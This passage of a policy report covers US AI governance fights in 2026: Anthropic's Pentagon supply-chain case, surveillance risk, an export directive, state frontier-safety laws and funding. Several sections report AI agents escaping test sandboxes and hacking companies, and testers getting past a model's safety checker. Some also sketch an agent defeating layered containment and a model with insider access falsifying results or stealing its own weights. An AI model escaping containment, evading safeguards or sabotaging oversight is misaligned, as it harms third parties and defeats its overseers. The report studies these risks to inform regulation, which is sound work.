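One way to test the two accounts of the motive is to ask how the government would have responded if Anthropic had behaved differently. If Anthropic had signed the clause on 27 February and kept criticising the government, Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that he would not have applied the label. That supports the D.C. Circuit's account. If it had refused politely and in private, the officials' language makes it doubtful that the President would still have told every agency to drop it and that Hegseth would have banned contractors from unrelated business with it. That supports Lin's account. The refusal may explain the exclusion from Pentagon systems, but the wider ban looks more like punishment for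 speech.

The majority's reading of the 2018 law matters to every developer. Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote switch in the Pentagon's copy of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". By this reasoning, training a model to refuse certain tasks can itself be the security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

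Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The September decision is the latest ruling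 found for this report.

### What "all lawful uses" would allow

A promise to obey the law does not protect people from surveillance that the law allows. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without the warrant they would need to collect the same data themselves. In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), EFF's Matthew Guariglia described how AI adds to this surveillance. A language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to its website, their reactions to its social media posts and their phone's location during services, even if nobody had prior grounds to suspect them of anything.

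Guariglia argued that privacy used to depend heavily on the cost of surveillance. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an analyst needs 40 hours to assemble one person's profile. A million profiles would take 40 million hours, or 20,000 analysts working for a year. If a model could produce each profile for a dollar, the whole set would cost $1 million. Surveillance that was once too expensive to use on a whole population could become affordable without any change in the law.

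His other main concern was secrecy. Agencies classify their methods and vendors protect their trade secrets, so when an agency buys a commercial model, outsiders may be unable to examine its training data, use or mistakes. Even a small error rate matters a great deal when agencies search for something rare. A system that screens 100 million people for 1,000 who are planning violence might find 99% of them and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 real plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Journalists or defence lawyers might notice this in a public program, but if the program were classified, people on the list might never learn why officials had questioned them, and a busy reviewer might approve each flag without checking it.

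Guariglia of EFF said Congress should step in when developers want guardrails and the military tries to override them. He called for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 votes to 199. He also wanted a law restoring checks on the executive's power to keep information classified. Unlike a clause in Anthropic's contract, a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier's model it used. OpenAI has already signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its technology for "all lawful purposes", according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*.

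### Early access to new models

On 2 June, two days before the hearing, the White House issued an executive order on early government access to frontier models. EFF describes the resulting system as voluntary, with the government encouraging developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before public release. Many people who fear a catastrophe want outside tests of this kind, and the 30 days could also help software companies fix weaknesses before attackers have the same model.

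In his oral testimony, Guariglia said that nothing in the order ensured that agencies would share the weaknesses they found. The National Security Agency once kept a flaw called EternalBlue secret to use for spying, and hostile governments and criminals later exploited it. Guariglia expects AI to make such secrets less valuable, because several parties using similar tools will find the same flaw. He also warned that companies in good standing with the administration could get the best security tools while others did not.

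In September, CDT and other advocates asked to see the unpublished evaluation framework, without which outsiders could not judge these risks. A developer preparing a submission needs to know what result would worry the government, and everyone else needs to know this to tell whether two models with similar results were treated similarly.

Secrecy also makes it harder to know how voluntary the system is. A developer that had watched the government sanction Anthropic for refusing a request might submit its models even if the order did not require it. The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which the groups cite in their brief, holding that officials may not use threats of legal sanctions to suppress speech indirectly. The government could publish the criteria, the deadlines and the reasons for its decisions without disclosing the attacks a model can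 carry out, which supporters of testing could reasonably want kept secret.

### The export directive

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

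Mythos was available only to selected partners. Anthropic had trained Fable, the public version, to refuse harmful hacking tasks, and a simpler program checked each request before it reached the model. Amazon's testers found ways past the checking program. The security expert Alex Stamos said in an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), that the testers had got Fable to find individual flaws and write short demonstrations of them, which other models on sale would do without any trick. The testers did not claim to have got Fable to search an enormous program for hours and produce complete working attacks, which is what Mythos does best. Stamos, who organised an open letter against the directive, thought the government had either panicked about something it did not fully understand or found an excuse to punish a company it disliked.

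The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules can restrict the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that letting foreigners use a model should not automatically count as a release, even though they might train a copy on its answers. The essay compares a model to ordinary compiled software, which users can run without receiving the technology behind it. Determined users might reconstruct some of that technology, but that possibility does not make every sale of the software a controlled release.

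Six days after the directive, EFF published its post "AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory". Noble and McSherry objected above all to the unequal treatment. Other models had similar hacking abilities, but their developers faced only the voluntary 30-day tests. They argued that AI rules should respond to real risks, take account of how the technology works and burden the public no more than necessary. They also blamed Anthropic for feeding public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release. (They call the directive an executive order, but it was a letter from the Commerce Department, separate from the order of 2 June.)

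EFF's factual case is stronger for Fable than for Mythos. Its post calls finding and exploiting software flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model, but Stamos, who wanted the directive lifted, considered Mythos the best model at this and especially good at writing working attacks. A regulator could have had fair grounds to treat Mythos differently, but the government would still have needed to state those grounds and apply them to the next model that reached the same level. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the government had reversed course by July and that Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

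A few days before the directive, Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted a short list of covered risks and protection against political favouritism. The government instead sent a letter. SE Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, concludes that the company had directly asked for what happened. The company had asked for a similar power, but under different conditions.

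### A regulator that can demand as well as suspend

Amodei and the Future of Life Institute share much of the civil-liberties groups' fear of concentrated power. In January Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies. But these groups see the state as the source of much of this danger, and many safety proposals would give the state more authority over developers. The groups have reason to ask whether an office that can suspend a model could just as easily force its developer to give the model to the military.

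A regulator usually could not legally force a developer to supply a system. Nothing described in the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to do so. But a regulator may have influence without ordering anything. Suppose a developer earns $30 million a day from a model, and the Pentagon wants it to drop a ban on domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract. If the developer refuses, it loses at most $200 million. If it also expects a regulator to find a reason to suspend the model for two weeks, refusal could cost another $420 million, so it might give in even if the regulator said nothing.

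The office would also make direct compulsion easier. Hegseth had no such office when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. A future secretary could get help from officials who already have test access to the model and know how its safeguards work.

Congress could reduce this danger by forbidding the regulator to order developers to supply a model or remove a safeguard, and by keeping the regulator's test access away from military and intelligence buyers. It should also exclude refusals that the developer intended and disclosed from the definition of loss of control. The Kill Switch bill covers a system that pursues a goal its developer "or operator" did not intend. If the Pentagon operates a model that refuses to profile protesters, an official could claim that the clause applies, even though the developer trained the model to refuse.

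Procedural protections also need consequences when the government violates them. In the California case, the Pentagon conceded that it made procedural errors. In the Washington case, the judges held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and lost. But a company whose main product is offline can't recover the lost weeks by responding later. A safety law could make an order lapse if the regulator skips a required step, with a short exception for real emergencies.

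People who fear a catastrophe can reply that the United States had no frontier regulator at the time. Officials used procurement and export laws that Congress had written for other purposes, so refusing to create a new office would not have protected Anthropic. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes heavy regulation, concluded from the export directive that Congress should pass a framework for AI. The reply is persuasive about the need for clear rules, but a carefully limited safety law would leave the older powers in place, and an official blocked by its safeguards could use those instead. To prevent this, Congress would have to narrow the 2018 supply chain law and the use of export controls against individual models in the same bill.

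### Building restraint into the model

Some libertarians trust neither the regulator nor the developer. Reason proposes training AI models to respect liberty, so that the models themselves refuse to spy on citizens or kill innocent people. The idea comes from the privacy activists who promoted strong encryption. Edward Snowden, who exposed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, advises developers to design software so that there is never "a head that the state can point a gun at".

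Encryption offers this kind of protection because a well-designed messaging service never has its users' keys and can't hand them over, even under threat. A model's refusals come from training, and its developer can retrain it to remove them, so the developer's executives are the sort of people Snowden wants to take out of danger. Publishing the weights would remove the developer's control, but would also let an agency download the model and retrain it on its own computers. Users sometimes get around a model's refusals without any retraining, as Amazon's testers got around Fable's checking program.

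Built-in restraint may still help, because it could stop a junior official from casually misusing a model. An agency that wanted to remove it would need engineers, time and probably a written order that a court or a journalist might later find. But Reason also endorses Snowden's view that a human should always be able to override an AI system. A model that no government could override would break that rule and alarm people who fear losing control of AI. If someone must be able to override the model, a law still has to settle who may do so and what they may order it to do.

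## Disclosure, testing and audit duties, and the states' right to impose them

The frontier AI laws that American states have passed so far mostly require developers to write down how they manage risks, publish part of it and send the rest to a state office. They give officials far less power than a shutdown order would. After the breaches of 2026, advocates and legislators called for stronger duties, while Congress was still arguing about whether states may impose such duties.

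### Seven duties in order of state power

The table lists the main duties in the order of how much power they give the state, starting with the least.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Leave employees who report dangers unpunished | Very little, since the employee usually goes to court |
| Publishing a safety plan | Explain in public how it manages risks | Penalise a missing plan or a false statement |
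| Incident reporting | Tell an agency when something goes badly wrong | Learn of the danger and ask questions |
| Audit | Let an outsider check its practices | Set the standard and approve the auditors |
| Isolating dangerous tests | Run certain tests in closed, monitored environments | Dictate how the developer runs its systems |
| Independent investigation | Hand over records and answer questions after an incident | Compel evidence and publish the findings |
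| Licensing | Wait for permission before training or release | Stop the model |

The details of a bill can change this order. An audit gives the state little power if the developer picks the auditor and nobody else sees the result, but a great deal if government staff work inside the company all year. A safety plan works like a licence if officials can reject it before a model is released.

An investigator who can demand documents may learn more than any auditor, though only after something has gone wrong. The United States limits that power in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel airlines and manufacturers to provide evidence about a crash, but it can't fine them or ground their aircraft, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by being honest with it. A similar board for AI would also separate the officials with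 the most access to a developer's systems from those who can punish it, making it harder to pressure a developer the way the Pentagon pressured Anthropic.

### What California and New York require

SB 53 relies on published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they may redact this framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before deploying it. Large developers must include the results of their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

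Some information goes only to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must send an agency their assessments of the risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how far a company follows its own framework.

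The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the law sets no standard for these disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The attorney general can punish a company for breaking its promises but not for promising little, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to keep those promises vague.

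Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must also accept reports from the public, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), so a company like Hugging Face could report an attack by someone else's model.

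The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and large developers must give them a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may not be protected. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation of the law, but a developer can create a catastrophic risk without breaking any law.

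New York was the second state to pass such a law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*). It resembles SB 53, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports.

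In both states the reporting deadline starts only when the developer knows about the incident, so a developer that monitors its tests badly can report very late without breaking either law. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

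### What a year of SB 53 has shown

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, so developers had worked under it for less than eleven months by mid-November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives an early assessment of the law.

According to the report, a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responds by letting companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check their claims. CDT's 2025 comments to the state used similar reasoning.

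Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the policy group that joined CDT in the September letter to the White House, objects that SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". ARI is right about the text of SB 53, which doesn't require an outside audit. The two laws on independent assessment and AI auditors that Newsom signed in 2026 partly meet the objection.

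Ziosi also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Basic choices were still open a year after the law passed, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these choices. The report lists one now at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI.

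There is little public evidence about how well the reporting works. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027, and California's public records law doesn't apply to the reports. For example, OpenAI took at least ten weeks to publicly disclose its GitHub incident, more than four times SB 53's deadline. It may have told the state privately and on time, or it may have decided that the incident did not fit the legal definition. Outsiders can't tell which happened or whether the law failed.

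So far the most visible effect has been on other legislatures. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### EFF's security proposals

EFF's two posts about the breaches also offer some guidance on what a security law should contain. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues asked legislators to close the gaps that let companies take unreasonable risks, and argued in September that stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach. They singled out tests and tasks highly likely to cause harm, whether a developer or a deployer runs them.

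A sandbox is a closed computing environment for running software that might misbehave. A strong sandbox either has no internet access or can reach only a few approved addresses, and any passwords inside it work nowhere else. Monitoring means a person or program watches the test as it runs and can stop it.

The November post by McKinney and Python was harsher. They wrote that some of the world's largest technology companies had failed to take basic precautions when testing frontier systems on machines connected to the internet. They said the incidents would probably not have occurred if the companies had followed common-sense security protocols.

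Anthropic's break-ins fit this diagnosis well. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Anthropic's models hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Someone could have found that mistake by checking the connection. The OpenAI case is less simple, because its agents escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about and so nobody could have fixed. Still, a second barrier might have stopped the agents, and better monitoring should have caught them sooner.

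The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may leave a gap because it mainly punishes people who break into computers on purpose. A developer whose agent breaks in without instructions may have been careless but not intended a break-in. Congress could extend the statute to cover carelessness, but EFF has campaigned for years to narrow it because prosecutors have used it against researchers and activists. A separate duty for companies that run dangerous tests would fit EFF's record better.

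Such a duty gives the state more power over how a company works than SB 53 does. But it doesn't let officials decide which models the company may publish, so it avoids most of the free-speech problems of a licence.

### When the model's own conduct is the hazard

In its proposals, EFF treats an escaping model much as security engineers treat any dangerous program. People who fear losing control of AI think this approach underestimates a system that searches for ways around its containment.

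Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in 10,000 test runs, and three barriers each stop 95% of the attempts that reach them. If the barriers fail independently, the expected number of escapes is:

10,000 × 0.05³ = 1.25

If the agent can use what it learned at one barrier to get past the other two, the number could be as high as 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. The figures are invented, but engineers who add layers of defence do rely on those layers failing independently, and a more capable model may be better at finding a weakness that all the layers share.

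Isolation also can't protect against a model that already has authorized access to a company's systems. Transformer reports that companies increasingly use models to write internal code and to monitor the development of later models. A model in that position could falsify experimental results, hide inconvenient findings or steer researchers in useless directions. A human insider could also take over a model that has no safeguards and order it to steal its own weights. Ordinary security practice is more useful against the human insider, because companies have long experience with access controls and disloyal staff.

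In Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026), Miranda Bogen, CDT's chief technologist, called the alarming rhetoric about the Hugging Face breach "very overblown". She thought the system did the kind of thing the test was meant to measure, but in an unexpected way, and that companies gain access to decision-makers by talking about very advanced capabilities. She still wanted people to find out how to prevent a repeat. Her description of the episode as a contained experiment that someone had "noted and caught" looks weaker after later reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first.

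EFF would probably answer that sabotage by a model is not yet a demonstrated risk, and that legislators should begin with failures they can document. Its two posts support that answer, but in them EFF doesn't claim that today's security practices would contain a much more capable system, or rule out further laws if such a danger appears. A supporter of alignment research can therefore accept everything EFF asks for and still want more. OpenAI takes this position in its own policy paper, where it lists alignment, monitoring, security and incident response among the things companies should strengthen in response to the incidents.

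Porcaro would also go further than EFF, but through liability. EFF's phrase "unreasonable risks" resembles ordinary negligence law, under which a company that takes reasonable care doesn't have to pay for accidents that still happen. Porcaro compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which stays dangerous however careful the crew is. Courts apply strict liability to such activities, so whoever carries them out must pay for the damage even if they took precautions.

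Suppose a company takes every reasonable precaution and a test still has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of damage to other people, for an expected damage of $5 million. Those people would bear it under negligence, but strict liability shifts it to the company, which then has a reason to cancel any test worth less to it than $5 million. Strict liability also doesn't require anyone to decide what best practice for AI agents is, which would suit a field where the practice keeps changing.

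Strict liability compensates victims after the harm, so it's of little use against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or kill the people entitled to sue. It could also encourage surveillance. Porcaro suggests that a hosting provider and a model's user might be jointly liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either. A provider that could be ruined by a user's conduct would want to monitor its users. Mozilla raised the same privacy problem when it objected to holding developers responsible for modified models.

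### Uses behind closed doors

Many proposals take effect when a company releases a model, but the breaches of 2026 happened before release. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center expert brief of 5 October, argues that safeguards must also cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". This puts a civil-liberties group close to the safety researchers who have warned about internal deployment.

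SB 53 only partly meets the demand. A state office receives the quarterly assessments of internal use, but the public sees only the redacted framework. Publishing every assessment in full could show attackers where a company is vulnerable. A state could instead publish how many serious problems each company reported, what type they were and how long the company took to notice them.

The administration's unpublished framework for reviewing new models raises the same concern about government. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the President's June order also called for a classified process to decide which models to review, so outsiders may not know which models are covered.

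### Who should investigate

Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, two coalitions asked for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. AI policy, safety and research organisations wrote to the Trump administration on 30 July. According to MeriTalk, they wanted the government to work with independent auditors to find out how the breach occurred, whether the safeguards and reporting were adequate, and what would prevent another.

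The next day Public Citizen and more than 40 other organisations wrote to Congress. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) puts the responsibility on OpenAI, which chose the system's capabilities, its objectives, the test environment and the safeguards. The signatories cite reports that the model was active outside that environment for about four days, and that the intrusion also affected a customer of another company, Modal Labs. They ask Congress to do three things:

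- open an investigation immediately
- examine whether the development and testing of frontier systems need stronger statutory safeguards and independent oversight
- preserve the power of states to respond to new AI risks and adopt stronger protections

The signatories include safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, EncodeAI, The Alliance for Secure AI and ARI. Public Knowledge and Demand Progress, whose work includes digital rights, also signed, as did the democracy group Common Cause, the Black Voters Matter Fund, an association of voice actors and many environmental groups. Ten individuals signed too, most of them academics, including the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. EFF, the ACLU, EPIC and CDT are not on the list, but their absence does not show that they disagreed.

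The breadth of the coalition is good evidence that the breach worried people far beyond the AI safety movement. It is less clear which law they want. The letter calls for binding safeguards but does not specify whether these should be audits, isolation rules or licences, and an environmental group worried about data centres might choose differently from the Future of Life Institute.

METR, an outside research group that tests AI models, investigated and published its own report in August. EFF relied on both that report and OpenAI's. But no law required OpenAI to let METR investigate, and a company with more to hide could refuse. That is the best argument for a statutory investigator, even for someone satisfied with this inquiry's outcome.

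### Standards and auditors

An auditor needs a standard to measure a company against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law for listing obligations without setting out the order they have to come in. Third-party audits, comparable transparency reports and evaluations of severe risks all depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. If a legislature required audits before anyone had agreed on how to test a model for loss of control, auditors would end up reviewing only paperwork.

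ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the federal government set binding safety standards for developers' frameworks. Companies and officials would develop the standards together from the best industry practice and revise them periodically. Outside assurance and public transparency would show whether developers meet them. The proposal would fix the weakness in SB 53 that lets a company write itself a modest plan. But it would also give the largest developers influence over the standards their smaller competitors must meet, which is the kind of industry capture EFF warned about in California.

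The Trump administration has considered giving the work to a new body. Lau and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that it might model a watchdog for frontier models on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and the securities regulator supervises. Such a body could hire experts quickly and pay them well. But freedom-of-information law does not apply to FINRA, and courts have generally not treated it as part of the government, so the Constitution's limits on officials mostly do not bind it. A civil-liberties group would want Congress to require by law that the new body follow both freedom-of-information rules and those constitutional limits.

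In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The bill would also set up a system for reporting safety incidents, but reporting would be voluntary. That would leave a federal regulator with less information about incidents than California's Office of Emergency Services already has a right to receive.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

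Federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can set a floor, as it did for medical privacy, where states may protect patients more strictly than federal rules require. It can also set a ceiling, as it did with the 2003 federal spam law, which displaced a stricter California law just before that law was due to take effect. The California law would have required marketers to get people's consent before emailing them.

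In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal AI rules in their place. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a funding condition. A state that enforced AI regulations would have lost federal broadband funding, according to Mondaq's *Trump Signs EO on AI Cybersecurity*. The Republicans hoped this change would satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with no real connection to the budget out of such bills.

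That month 141 organisations wrote to House leaders to oppose the ban. The signatories included Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, the Southern Poverty Law Center and a union of workers at Google's parent company. They argued that even a company that deliberately designed an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm would not be accountable to legislators or the public. They were right about laws written specifically for AI, but the claim was somewhat overstated because the ban had exceptions for general laws that treat AI like any other technology.

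EFF opposed the ban for a different reason. *Stopping States From Passing AI Laws for the Next Decade* (2025) argued that the industry had changed so much in three years that nobody could imagine what it would look like in ten, and that state legislators had to be able to respond. EFF was defending the states' right to pass even laws it might oppose. It wrote that it supports some state AI bills and opposes others, and a year earlier it had counted the defeat of California's SB 1047 as a victory.

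On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried again later that year through the annual defence bill. EFF wrote to Congress that its objections would also apply to a separate bill or an executive order. It said a broad moratorium, or punishing states that had passed AI laws, would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules".

### From the executive order to a federal bargain

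On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order in which he favoured a "minimally burdensome" federal regime and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. In February 2026, Mondaq reported no public sign that the task force had taken action against any state law.

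The administration followed with a framework for legislation on 20 March. *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (Mushahwar, Wagner and Kaletka, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, argues that displacing state AI laws redirects accountability without ending it, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sector-specific regulators and private lawsuits would remain. That is true, but regulators and courts mostly act after someone has been harmed or misled. For example, the FTC can pursue a developer that publishes a false safety claim, but its general power over deceptive practices does not require a developer that has made no claims to publish a safety plan or report an escaped agent.

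In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered states and safety groups concessions in return for limits on state AI regulation. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would prevent states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Would Reshape AI Regulation* (2026). The 269-page draft also includes federal duties, which Lau and colleagues describe.

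| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Draft |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | To federal regulators |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Twice a year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per day |

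On paper the federal draft is stricter than either state law. A violation that lasts 30 days could cost a company $30 million. The daily fine would be almost three quarters of average daily revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, but only a little over 1% for one with $30 billion, so the largest companies might still be able to afford to delay.

The draft also matches EFF's preference for regulating uses of AI rather than models. It would override state laws about models, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but keep laws about uses, such as rules on AI in hiring or policing. Someone who shares that preference could find the draft much easier to accept than the 2025 ban. But the two kinds of law are hard to separate. If a state required developers to test a model for racial bias before selling it to employers, its purpose would concern a use, but the duty would fall on development,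 and a company would go to court to have the requirement set aside.

Civil-society organisations, AI safety advocates and labour groups all criticised the draft's preemption, as Lau and colleagues report.

### What each side would accept

The strongest reason for preemption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California forbids a training method, people in Texas also lose the models it would have produced, though they never voted for the officials who decided. Fifty different reporting forms would also cost money without making anyone safer. But the states have not created such different requirements so far, since New York deliberately based its law on California's.

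Civil-liberties and safety groups oppose federal preemption of state AI laws for different reasons. Civil-liberties groups want states to stay free to regulate police, landlords, employers and data brokers, because many of people's protections against those users of AI come from state law. Safety groups usually think that the risk of losing control of AI calls for national or international rules, and some would gladly exchange SB 53 for a strong federal law. They oppose preemption mainly because they fear it would come with a weaker federal law or none at all.

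ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes an unusually specific offer from the safety side. States would keep their full authority until Congress had both enacted and implemented a "truly strong" federal framework. They would then give up authority only over cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Because states could still require the bias test described above, civil-liberties groups would find this offer much easier to accept than one that divided state and federal authority between development and use.

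ARI's condition about implementation would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place until the federal rules were working. If Congress instead displaced state laws for three years from the day it passed a bill, and regulators needed 18 months to write the rules, nobody would enforce frontier duties for half of that time.

The signatories of the July letter, including ARI, in effect asked Congress for a federal floor, with safeguards that states could still strengthen. EFF has rejected preemption in a defence bill, a separate bill and an executive order, which leaves little room for a deal that trades preemption for federal safeguards. A federal floor would avoid EFF's objection to preemption, though EFF would still judge each duty in the law separately.

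Congress may face this choice again soon. LaCasse reports that the senators negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September include Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that drafted the broadband version of the 2025 ban. One part of SB 53 could help them because it lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal requirements are at least as strict. If other states did the same, companies could file a single report about each incident, and states could still require more if the federal rules were too weak.

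## Who should pay for AI safety research, and for what?

Auditors cannot check a frontier model until someone has worked out how to test it, and an investigator needs people who can interpret what 1,200 agents did. That work costs money, and whoever funds it has a large say in which dangers researchers study. Outside the AI companies, a few wealthy donors appear to provide most of the funding. AlgorithmWatch objects both to what these donors fund and to the influence their money gives them. People who fear a catastrophe reply that the whole field is tiny compared with the AI industry.

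### Four kinds of spending

People use the phrase "AI safety funding" for alignment research and for at least three other kinds of spending:

- Security and misuse testing looks for ways to steal a model, get round its safeguards or use it in an attack.
- Accountability research examines how AI systems treat people and who is answerable for the result, through audits, measurements of bias and assessments of the effect on rights.
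- Public computing gives researchers access to chips that a government owns or rents, whatever they study.

Four imaginary grants show how far these overlap.

| Grant | Alignment | Security and misuse | Accountability | Need for public computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tools, which explain a model's answers from the numbers inside it | Main purpose | Can uncover a hidden fault | Can show that a model treats a postcode as a stand-in for race | High |
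| Tests for weapons-related knowledge | Slight | Main purpose | Lets outsiders check a company's safety claims | Moderate |
| Audit of a welfare algorithm | Slight, since the system may do exactly what the agency intended | Slight | Main purpose | Low |
| Legal aid for people harmed by automated decisions | None | None | Not research, but a lawsuit can force an agency to hand over records | None |

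It is hard to tell who will benefit from a grant just because it is labeled interpretability research. A research funder could turn down legal aid because it isn't labeled research, even though it may be the quickest way to find out how a system works.

Real institutions also mix these categories. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes TRAILS, a four-university institute with $20 million from two federal agencies. Its five latest small grants include work on safer autonomous drones, rebuilding people's trust after an AI system fails, and helping local governments with AI policy.

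### AlgorithmWatch on the money

In AlgorithmWatch's philosophical case against longtermism, Loi and colleagues also complain that the alignment of superintelligence receives far too much money. They cite OpenAI's grants for work on "superhuman AI systems", Britain's Alignment Project, and $336 million from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

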